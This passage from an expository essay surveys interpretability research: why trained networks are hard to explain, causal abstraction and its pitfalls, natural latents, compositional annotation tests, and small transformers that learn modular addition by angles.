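Trained networks may be much easier to explain than the networks in these proofs. To show that reversing a decision is hard, Barceló and colleagues constructed networks that encode a difficult puzzle about graphs, so that a quick explanation of the network would solve the puzzle. Networks trained for practical tasks, such as recommending films, are not built this way. Engineers also routinely solve large NP-complete problems with programs called SAT solvers, which often work well even though the problems are hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers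 could translate circuit problems about a single input into a form these programs accept.

To justify this optimism, someone would have to identify the structure that makes trained networks easier to explain and design an algorithm that reliably uses it. Adolfi and colleagues accept that such structure is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find unfaithful circuits. This is fairly weak evidence, since the methods might be bad. Hard cases can also be created deliberately, since cryptography implies that some programs can be written so that no efficient algorithm can uncover how they work.

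### Explanations that are usually right

Perhaps people don't need a reason that is sufficient in every case. A probabilistic explanation names a few features that make the model's answer likely. If each of the bank's three features is present in half of applicants, independently of the others, then an applicant with a job, like Maria, has a 75% chance of approval.

This relaxation doesn't help much for single decisions. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) reviews results showing that the smallest set of features that makes an answer likely enough is still hard to find, for decision trees as well as neural networks. Even a rough approximation of the set's size is hard to guarantee.

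Their own, more encouraging result is about a model's behaviour as a whole. Pick a set of features, draw one applicant at random, and then draw another who matches the first on those features but is otherwise random. The relevance of the set is the probability that the model gives both applicants the same answer. For the guarantor alone, the calculation goes as follows:

- Half of applicants have a guarantor, and the bank approves all of them.
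- Of those without one, the bank approves a quarter. Two of them therefore get the same answer with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8.
- The relevance is ½ × 1 + ½ × 5/8 = 13/16, or about 81%.

For a job alone, the relevance is 9/16, or about 56%. So someone who can learn only one thing about the applicants should ask about guarantors.

Koriche and Bounia give an algorithm that finds a set of at most k features whose relevance is, with high probability, within ε of the best possible. It needs only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, not its weights. The running time depends on (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes-or-no features and ε = 0.1, this is about 41 million when k is four but more than 10¹⁷ when k is eight. The restriction to small k may be acceptable, because the psychological research they cite suggests that people can handle only four or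 five interacting variables.

But the best small explanation can still be bad. For parity, a set that leaves out even one input predicts the output no better than chance. The guarantee also requires the features to be independent, and features like jobs and savings are not. A list of important features also doesn't show how the network uses them, so explaining why the model works would require combining the method with something else.

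### One behaviour, several circuits

Maria's loan has two sufficient reasons that cannot be shortened, and the bank could truthfully give her either. The same can happen inside a network. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because the two are the same size.

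An intervention settles which account is correct. If the input is 1 but we force A to be 0, the network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit containing only B, so the correct account includes both.

Real networks can have many more candidate explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed every valid explanation. They got multiple answers both when they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, and when they proposed an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network. A single network could contain several error-free circuits, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the same causal tests. The number of explanations grew dramatically with network size.

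A circuit can have more than one interpretation, even if it is a single gate. Suppose a gate's output is high only when both its inputs are high. This is an AND gate if high means "true", but an OR gate if low means "true", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

Having several explanations is often harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, by its definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, although not a very useful one. A less detailed account of the same circuit can be equally true, just as a program has both machine code and an English description. Two accounts conflict only if they lead to different predictions, for example about what happens when someone changes part of the network.

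It is unclear how often circuits found in language models conflict in this way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs for a fixed task produced circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven choices an analyst must make, using only defensible options, produced circuits that were not interchangeable. If that second result is typical, a published circuit partly reflects the analyst's choices.

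In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied this problem on a smaller scale, using three language models with between one and two billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those recorded when the model was asked only for the country. Across the three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France, in this example) to the final one (Paris) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

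Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Usually a few neurons were enough to change the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. There may be more alternatives among the neurons that were not selected.

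Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a group of neurons can pass a standard test without holding the relevant information. In a smaller model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons did not store facts about capitals, however, because replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. They produced nearly the same signal for every question, and the model depended on that signal each time.

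Whether it matters that a model has more than one valid explanation depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only wants to predict the model's answers can use any explanation that predicts them well. An engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability has to know about every circuit that can produce it, since deleting one may leave another intact.

### Reading an algorithm into a network

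Researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in a network often rely on causal abstraction. Under this approach, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always have the same effect.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that can be simplified to four numbers, split into a left pair and a right pair. A pair matches if its two numbers are equal. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. An obvious algorithm first stores whether the left pair matches as a variable L, then compares L with whether the right pair matches. For the input 3, 3, 5, 8, L is true but the right pair doesn't match, so the answer is no. For 1, 4, 6, 6, L is false. If we copy this value of L into the first calculation, the algorithm compares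 false with false and the answer becomes yes. If a network trained on the task also stores L somewhere, copying the corresponding activations should change its answer to yes too. Researchers make many such swaps and count how often the network and the algorithm agree.

L may be spread over many neurons, so they first train a translation map, φ. This is a reversible function that re-expresses the activations, h, in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold L. The swap takes place in those coordinates:

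new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the coordinates for L taken from the other input)

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, any network can pass this test for any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input exactly, so φ can in effect contain a huge lookup table that gives the right activations for every swap. Because φ can supply the algorithm itself, passing the test reveals nothing about the network.

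The problem also arises in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were at a café, and Tom gave the cup to", where the answer is Anna. With a flexible enough map, an algorithm for this task matched language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. But the map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for those inputs too.

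### Restricting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to contain an arbitrary lookup table. Sutter and colleagues found that, in a model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's success rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. A sufficiently flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

A linear map is only appropriate if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a variable non-linearly and using it in its computation, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. Most researchers search with linear methods, so they could easily have missed non-linear variables in large models.

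Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a made-up grammar rule in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" a plural one. No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may have one direction in its activations, g, that distinguishes men from women, and another, v, that controls the verb. Negative values of v give a singular verb and positive values a plural one.

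Suppose g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and v is −1 for both, so both correctly get a singular verb. The model uses these two directions independently, but a linear map can connect them by using the new coordinates u = g and w = v − g. For "the man", u is −1 and w is 0. Replacing u with its value for "the woman" and converting back gives v = w + u = 0 + 1 = 1, so the verb becomes plural, as the false rule predicts.

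Sutter and colleagues found such a map in a real language model, and then a less obvious case in a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, and it seems plausible that a model does too. The researchers found a linear map that appeared to locate the carry, because replacing its value with the value from a sum without a carry tended to lower the answer by ten, for example from 91 to 81. But deleting the part of the activations that the map used only reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%.

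To make a restricted map convincing, researchers therefore have to show that the model normally uses the variable they found. One sign is that the direction that distinguishes the inputs matches the direction that changes the output. These two directions were at right angles in the addition case but lined up for ordinary subject-verb agreement. Deleting the variable is also a useful test, but it isn't decisive because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

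## Arguments about program structure and human concepts

If researchers could list every variable a network uses and how each one depends on the others, they would have its algorithm, but they might still not know what the variables stand for. To understand the list, a person needs to know what each variable stands for and be able to consider a few of them at a time.

### Parts that interact weakly

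In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon called a system nearly decomposable if it divides into subsystems whose components interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those in other subsystems. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

Suppose one room has two cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees, and the room next door has two at 24 and 30. After a few hours, both cubicles in the colder room are close to 15 degrees and both in the warmer room are close to 27. After several days, the whole building is close to 21. During the first few hours, someone can predict the temperatures in one room while ignoring the other. After that, one thermometer in each room is enough to predict how the temperatures change.

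The equations for heat flow contain a coefficient for each pair of cubicles, which gives the rate of flow per degree of difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large coefficients fall into blocks, and everything outside the blocks is at most some small number ε:

```
           room 1    room 2
room 1     large     ≤ ε
room 2     ≤ ε       large
```

Simon concluded that each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. A person can therefore describe the system as an outline, with main headings and subheadings, and lose very little information.

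Simon admitted that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property. He still expected it to be common in nature, because complex systems evolve much faster if they can build on stable intermediate forms. Opening a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would take about fifty billion billion attempts by trial and error, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting.

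He also left open the possibility that the world seems hierarchical because people fail to notice or understand the parts that aren't. The same bias could affect research on neural networks, since researchers can only publish the circuits they managed to isolate.

### Search and design

Alex Flint doubts that training produces such parts. In *Search versus design* (2020), he says that engineers alternate between building something that works and rearranging it into pieces they can describe. Each piece gets a "helpful story", an account that is simple and accurate. A programmer who uses a database, for example, can think about rows and tables without knowing which bits change in memory.

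Flint defines an artefact as comprehensible if it has a helpful story and consists of comprehensible parts, with only limited extra machinery to join them. A car meets this definition, as do its engine and the engine's parts. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs has a helpful story as a whole, since it takes in an image and outputs a label, but nobody knows how to divide it into crisp parts with stories of their own.

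Flint calls machine learning a form of search because it tries a huge number of candidates and keeps those that score well. This search doesn't require an explanation of why a candidate works. Only a tiny share of valid Python programs would pass a code review, and Flint expects a procedure that doesn't select for comprehensibility to produce programs that wouldn't. He would not trust a network to sort numbers in a safety-critical system even if it had passed every test, because some lists will be longer than any in the tests. He would first want to take the network apart and write down what each piece does.

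Even if most programs are tangled, trained networks may not be, because training doesn't pick programs at random. The counting argument about random functions has the same gap. Simon's safe example suggests that search might favour separate parts because it goes faster when it can improve one part without spoiling the rest. But training adjusts all the weights of a network at once, so the comparison is loose. Evolution is also a kind of search, and it produced separate parts such as organs and cells, but Flint points out that after centuries of study people still understand trees much less well than cars. Some small trained networks have fractured representations, while others, trained to use few connections, are easier to take apart.

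Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work Flint reviews, argues that people need not accept models that are too complex to read. She reasons that a finite dataset can't determine a single best model, so many models usually perform almost equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple enough to read.

Flint likes this argument but thinks simplicity is the wrong measure. People easily follow complicated social situations, while a ring in abstract algebra takes training to understand even though its definition is short. He suggests measuring the shortest description of a model in terms of concepts the reader already has, where using one of those concepts adds nothing extra to the length. A model could then be easy for one reader and hard for another, depending on which concepts each already has.

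### What the labels do

Words can also make a model look more readable than it is. Researchers often contrast neural networks with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued against this contrast in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Here it is with its usual labels, and again with random strings in their place:

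```
season → sprinkler → wet pavement → slippery pavement
season → rain      → wet pavement

k7q → zx4 → m3v → t6b
k7q → p09 → m3v
```

The same mathematics could also describe someone's sleep. The season affects the temperature of the bedroom and how much the person exercises, both of these affect how well she sleeps, and her sleep affects how much she gets done the next day. A program that uses the diagram does the same calculations with either set of labels, and nothing in the formalism connects the word "rain" to actual rain.

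Wentworth argues that interpretability is about making this connection. Researchers who find a neuron that reliably responds to trees have learned what the neuron stands for. The equivalent task for a causal diagram is to work out what each variable tracks without seeing its label, and he claims that people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. Someone who sees a variable called "tree" may not realise there is anything to check. In his view, unlabelled networks at least make it clear how little people know.

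One reader replied that Wentworth's title was too strong, because a diagram that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is clearly easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000. Neither would be readable if the diagram needed a trillion numbers and the network a quadrillion. The objection seems right, but it still allows the weaker, important claim that writing a model as a causal diagram doesn't make it readable.

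A label in a small handmade model also usually has a basis outside the model. If the variable "rain" gets its value from a rain gauge, the gauge connects it to rain, and anyone can check the gauge. A large learned model consists mostly of variables formed during training, with no such instrument to connect them to the world.

### Corners and pixels

A small experiment with decision trees shows how much the choice of variables matters. A programmer trained trees to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Some of the trees used five measurements: the brightness of the image, the brightness of the digit's outline, the number of corners in the outline, and the digit's width and height. Another tree used the 784 raw pixel values.

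| Inputs | Levels of tests | Accuracy on the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Five measurements | 3 | 33% |
| Five measurements | 10 | about 50% |
| 784 pixels | 3 | 50% |

The pixel tree also classified about half of new images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. A tree with three levels has at most eight endpoints, so it can predict at most eight of the ten digits.

A person can step through either of the three-level trees in seconds, which makes both simulatable. But only the tree that uses measurements classifies digits for reasons that a person can follow. It classifies any digit less than 7.5 pixels wide as a 1, which makes sense because 1 is usually the thinnest digit. A person can also predict that it will misclassify a 1 with a broad base. Lower down, it uses the number of corners to tell 4s from 7s.

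The pixel tree tests whether particular pixels are brighter than some threshold. A pixel is as definite as a width, and people know what the variable refers to, but they don't know why that pixel should matter. So a variable must stand for something in the world, and people must also be able to see what it has to do with the question.

The tree that used readable measurements needed ten levels to match the pixel tree's accuracy, so it could contain up to 1,023 tests instead of seven. However, one person chose the five measurements by hand, and better ones might close the gap, as Rudin would expect.

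Models that work on pixels can be readable too. The programmer also trained a linear model on the same images, with one weight per pixel for each digit. The 784 weights for the digit 0 would mean nothing to anyone as a list. But when the programmer arranged them in a 28 by 28 grid and coloured them by value, the positive weights formed a rough curve around an empty centre. The weights for 3 showed the curves of a 3. The grid let people compare the weights with a shape they already knew.

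### Concepts that must translate

Labelling a machine's variables would be easier if people and machines tended to form the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind learning about the same world will converge on many of the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. It also cites similarities between the internal representations of different neural networks.

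Their main contribution is a theorem about when one concept must be translatable into another. They treat a concept as a latent variable, which is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the connection between them with a latent Λ, and Bob may use a different one. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever it is. Two conditions matter:

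mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. A latent that meets both conditions is called natural.

For example, suppose a factory fills two boxes with sweets from one batch, either all red or all blue, and puts a random number of them in each box. The colour is a natural latent because opening either box reveals it, and someone who already knows the colour learns nothing about one box by opening the other.

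The central theorem concerns any two latents Λ and Λ′:

if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ′ = g(Λ) for some function g

Intuitively, the mediator must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Λ′. A natural latent is therefore a function of every possible mediator. If Bob explains the two boxes by their dye lot number, that number must determine the colour.

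Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because it trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result survives if the conditions hold only approximately:

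H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains once Λ is known. On the right, ε_med measures how far Λ is from mediating perfectly, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing only one observation. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often. The two batches nearly always agree, so ε_red is about 0.058 bits. Since ε_med is zero, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

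If a machine's concept is natural, it must be a function of whatever latents people use to explain the same observations. This direction matters most for legibility because it means people already have the ingredients of the machine's concept. But natural latents don't always exist. If the factory puts somewhat more sweets in both boxes on busy days, the colour no longer explains everything the boxes have in common, and nobody can tell for certain from either box whether the day was busy. The theorem also requires both sides to make the same predictions about the two observations, so it doesn't cover cases where a machine predicts better than people.

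A more serious limitation is that the function g can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof of the converse relies on this when it lets Bob use a raw observation as his concept. The pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a red bicycle, but a list of pixel values doesn't make this easy to see. So a concept that is translatable in principle can still be illegible in practice. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity will represent natural latents more directly, because a natural latent is the least information that links the observations. This intuition is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

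### Simplifying a computation

Natural latents concern what a model represents about the world. Erik Jenner, in *Research agenda* (2023), asks instead what makes a good simplified account of a computation. He describes a computation as a memory state m and a function f that takes one step. An abstraction α throws away part of the memory state. For α to respect the structure of the computation, there must be a simplified step g such that

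α(f(m)) = g(α(m))

An abstraction is good if taking a step and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then taking a step. For a counter that repeatedly adds 7, the last digit is a good abstraction because it determines the next number's last digit. The first digit is not a good abstraction, because 12 and 13 both start with 1, but the counter takes them to 19 and 20, which start with different digits.

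An abstraction that keeps the whole memory state also meets this condition, as does one that keeps nothing, but neither is useful. Jenner therefore adds that a good abstraction should be as small as possible and should help predict the outputs someone cares about. He admits that making these requirements precise is much of the difficulty. Sutter and colleagues found a similar weakness in causal abstraction, where almost any network can pass the test if the translation map is unrestricted.

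Jenner distinguishes two reasons people can't read a network. It is too big, and weights are a poor format for human thought. His framework is meant to address the size problem. He notes that a neural network is equivalent to a decision tree, but that looking at the tree wouldn't explain how the network works. His agenda contains no theorems or experiments, and he leaves open whether people could understand the most useful abstractions.

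### Annotated parts and annotated combinations

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test that resembles Flint's idea of parts with stories. In their test, an annotation identifies a part of a model, states in plain words what it does, and gives evidence that the intended audience accepts, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the part. A model passes if annotations cover every part and further annotations explain how the parts combine, all the way up to the whole model. The combinations need their own annotations because someone may know that one part calculates a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the two.

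Merry and colleagues applied the test to PREDICT, a model that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. They annotated each predictor, arranged the predictors in four groups (such as demographics and treatment effects), and explained how the groups combine. According to one annotation, each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%. Ten extra years therefore roughly double the risk for someone with average blood pressure and no diabetes.

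A linear model with 10,000 inputs is a harder case. Each weight is easy to annotate, and the output is the sum of all 10,000 contributions, but knowing this gives the reader no useful picture of the model. To form one, she would need to sort the inputs into meaningful groups, which may not exist.

Merry and colleagues also consider a small network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. It has 336 connections and therefore 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, sets of connections that could count as a part. They conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. The number alone doesn't show this, because researchers don't have to try every set to find a circuit. Olah and colleagues, for example, found their car circuit in a much larger network. A more convincing argument is that dense connections, unlike sparse ones,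 give a reader no hint about where one part ends and another begins.

Merry and colleagues present their test as sufficient for explainability but not necessary. It is sufficient almost by definition, because it requires annotations that the audience understands and accepts. The pixel tree shows why this requirement matters. Every path through the tree has a true annotation of the form "if these three pixels have these values, answer 7", and exactly one path applies to each image. These annotations cover the whole tree but don't help the reader understand it. A model that passes the test can still be inaccurate, since people can fully explain a model that is wrong about the world.

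### Readers who lack the concept

An annotation has to use concepts the reader has, and sometimes the reader has no suitable one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment researcher, explores this problem in a dialogue, *koan divining alien datastructures from ram activations* (2024). In it, someone wants to understand a running computer but can only watch its memory. The program uses a hash table, which the observer has never heard of.

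A hash table stores each item at a position that the program calculates from the item itself, so it can find the item again without searching. The calculation scatters items seemingly at random, and sometimes two get the same position. The pattern changes with the data and may change each time the program starts. An expert might recognise a hash table from these collisions, but someone without the concept could study correlations for years, or even train a model to predict the next state of the memory, without discovering it.

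Benson-Tilsen advises leaving the mysterious machine and programming a computer to do something difficult and useful. A programmer who must keep looking things up in long lists has a reason to invent the hash table, and may then recognise it in the machine. In another version, the computer is alien and uses a structure that no human knows. People eventually invent the same structure for their own purposes and name it the J-tree, without having deciphered the alien machine. On this view, the fastest way to understand a learned model may be to work on the problem the model solves.

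Existing tools can find some of a program's structure by analysing its memory alone. *Digging For Data Structures* (Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, 2008) presents Laika, a system that finds data structures in a snapshot of a program's memory. Laika looks for repeated patterns, because almost all programs store many copies of a few templates. But programmers learn to organise their work this way, and a trained network might not have such tidy templates. Finding a structure is also easier than working out what it is for.

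Experienced reverse engineers rely even more on knowing how programmers think. fail0verflow, a group known for breaking the security of games consoles, writes in *Unprogramming* that 90% of the work is trying to understand how the developer thought about the problem. This knowledge would not help with alien technology. Trained networks have no developer who planned their circuits, although a network that learned from human writing may be less alien than Benson-Tilsen's computer.

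### Clean learners with opaque contents

Some researchers hope to avoid unreadable networks by writing an elegant learning program that they fully understand. Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of intelligence, argued in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (May 2025) that this would not help much. He thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until its contents looked like noise.

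A commenter made a point much like Lillicrap and Kording's about balloons. A program must either include facts like "tyres are usually black" in its source code, which makes the code enormous and tangled, or learn them. Its learning algorithm might be simple and readable, but so was the one behind GPT-3, a language model that most people consider inscrutable.

Wyeth calls his argument intuitive speculation, and some of his reasons are stronger than others. One reason is a theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. This is good reason to expect a capable system to be large, but a large system can still be well organised.

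Wyeth also suggests that understanding is a kind of compression, and that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Trained networks are far from this limit, however, since the image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording discussed could still be compressed a great deal. Another argument uses Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for some problems there is no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of much faster ones. A program might therefore keep accumulating special tricks as it improves, but it is unclear whether the theorem's artificial problems have much in common with practical ones.

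### What is necessary and what is enough

Near-decomposability makes a system easier to understand, but people can understand some systems without it. If everyone in a crowd claps at the average tempo of everyone else, each person affects all the others equally. The crowd has no weakly connected parts, yet one sentence is enough to explain what it does. Readers need some regularity that lets them ignore most of the detail, and weakly interacting parts are only one common form of it. Near-decomposability also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a model can divide neatly into parts that mean nothing to the reader.

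To understand why a model works, a person needs to connect its parts with concepts that she has or can learn. These concepts don't have to be natural latents. Naturalness is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible Bob, but she only has to understand one particular network, and she may share a concept with it for another reason, such as the network having learned it from people.

The compositional test is sufficient, but it can only confirm an explanation someone has already found, not predict which models have one. GPT-3 shows that a readable learning algorithm is not sufficient.

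The more ambitious claims on both sides are still conjectures. The optimistic case requires that training tends to produce separable parts, that these parts often correspond to natural latents, and that people can learn the concepts they lack. Flint expects search to produce tangles, and Wyeth expects good learners to end up full of noise, but these claims are no better established. All of these claims depend on what training does in practice, which researchers can check most thoroughly in networks small enough to analyze completely.

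## Experiments on small trained networks

When a network is small and researchers already know its task, they can run the network on every possible input and compare its internal workings with the methods people use. A popular test case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

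### Addition by angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right but failed on the others, then generalised to nearly all of them after about 10,000 passes through the data. This sudden, delayed improvement is called grokking.

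The network learned to add by turning numbers into angles, unlike the method taught in school. Using angles also works modulo 7. If the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees. That is the position of 2, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them with identities from trigonometry, such as

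cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every candidate answer c by how closely its angle matches the total. With one circle, the right answer gets a score of 1, but its neighbours get 0.62, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore uses several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. On circle k, adding one moves k places instead of one. The total score is

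score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), summed over k = 1, 2, 3

For 5 + 4, this gives:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. For a wrong answer, the cosines for k = 0 to 6 add up to zero, because seven evenly spaced points on a circle balance around its centre. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. The cosines for k = 4, 5 and 6 equal those for 3, 2 and 1, so the three in the score add up to half of −1.

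There are 56 such circles modulo 113, and the network used five. With only the first circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. Using several circles makes this margin much larger, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that this account is faithful. A formula with five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's output lowered the error on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The account also helped explain grokking. The angle method developed gradually while the network still failed on new pairs, and accuracy on those pairs jumped later, when a training penalty on large weights removed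 the memorised answers.

A schoolchild who adds by carrying would find this method alien. If she can read a clock, she could follow the use of a single circle, but not the use of five at once or the reason for the cosines. Anyone who knows Fourier analysis, which breaks functions down into waves, would recognize the technique of adding waves that all peak at the same place and mostly cancel elsewhere. The researchers needed this background to find the method, since the pattern in the weights only became obvious after a Fourier transform. This fits Flint's suggestion that the length of a description should depend on the concepts the reader already has.

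A reader who knows about waves still has to choose the right ones. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but researchers who applied the usual transform to them found a dense mixture of frequencies and concluded that the method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mixture came from the choice of transform. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If we list the numbers in that order, starting from place 0, we can multiply them by adding their places. For example, to multiply 5 by 4, we add their places, 5 and 4, to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. Place 3 holds 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. With a transform based on this order, the network's number representations involve only a few frequencies, and the method turns out to be addition by angles again, in a different notation, as with number scrabble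 and the magic square.

### The clock and the pizza

Small changes to a network's design can change the method it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention seemed to add angles as above, a method the researchers called the Clock. Another version, whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, had no easy way to multiply cosines and sines, and instead took the midpoint of the two points on the circle. The researchers called this method the Pizza because midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza.

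Modulo 7, four pairs of numbers add up to 2, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre of the circle:

| Pair | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.22 |

Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. But all the lines cross at the centre, so the answer is hard to tell when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre. The Pizza, unlike the Clock, therefore predicts weaker scores for such pairs. With only one circle left in the equal-attention network, a formula for the Pizza explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock. The network's accuracy fell to 33% with one circle but recovered to 91% with three, because each circle has different weak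 spots.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually and found a sharp switch between the two methods. However, only 34% of their one-layer networks, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work. The well-understood networks are therefore a minority, even for this simple task.

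Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues have since disputed the difference between the Clock and the Pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded one trained network of each type and looked at all the neurons for a given frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed nearly the same flat disc, as the Pizza predicts. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their proof relies on idealised neurons, but their measurements support it. They did find a doughnut shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side, and showed that the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut.

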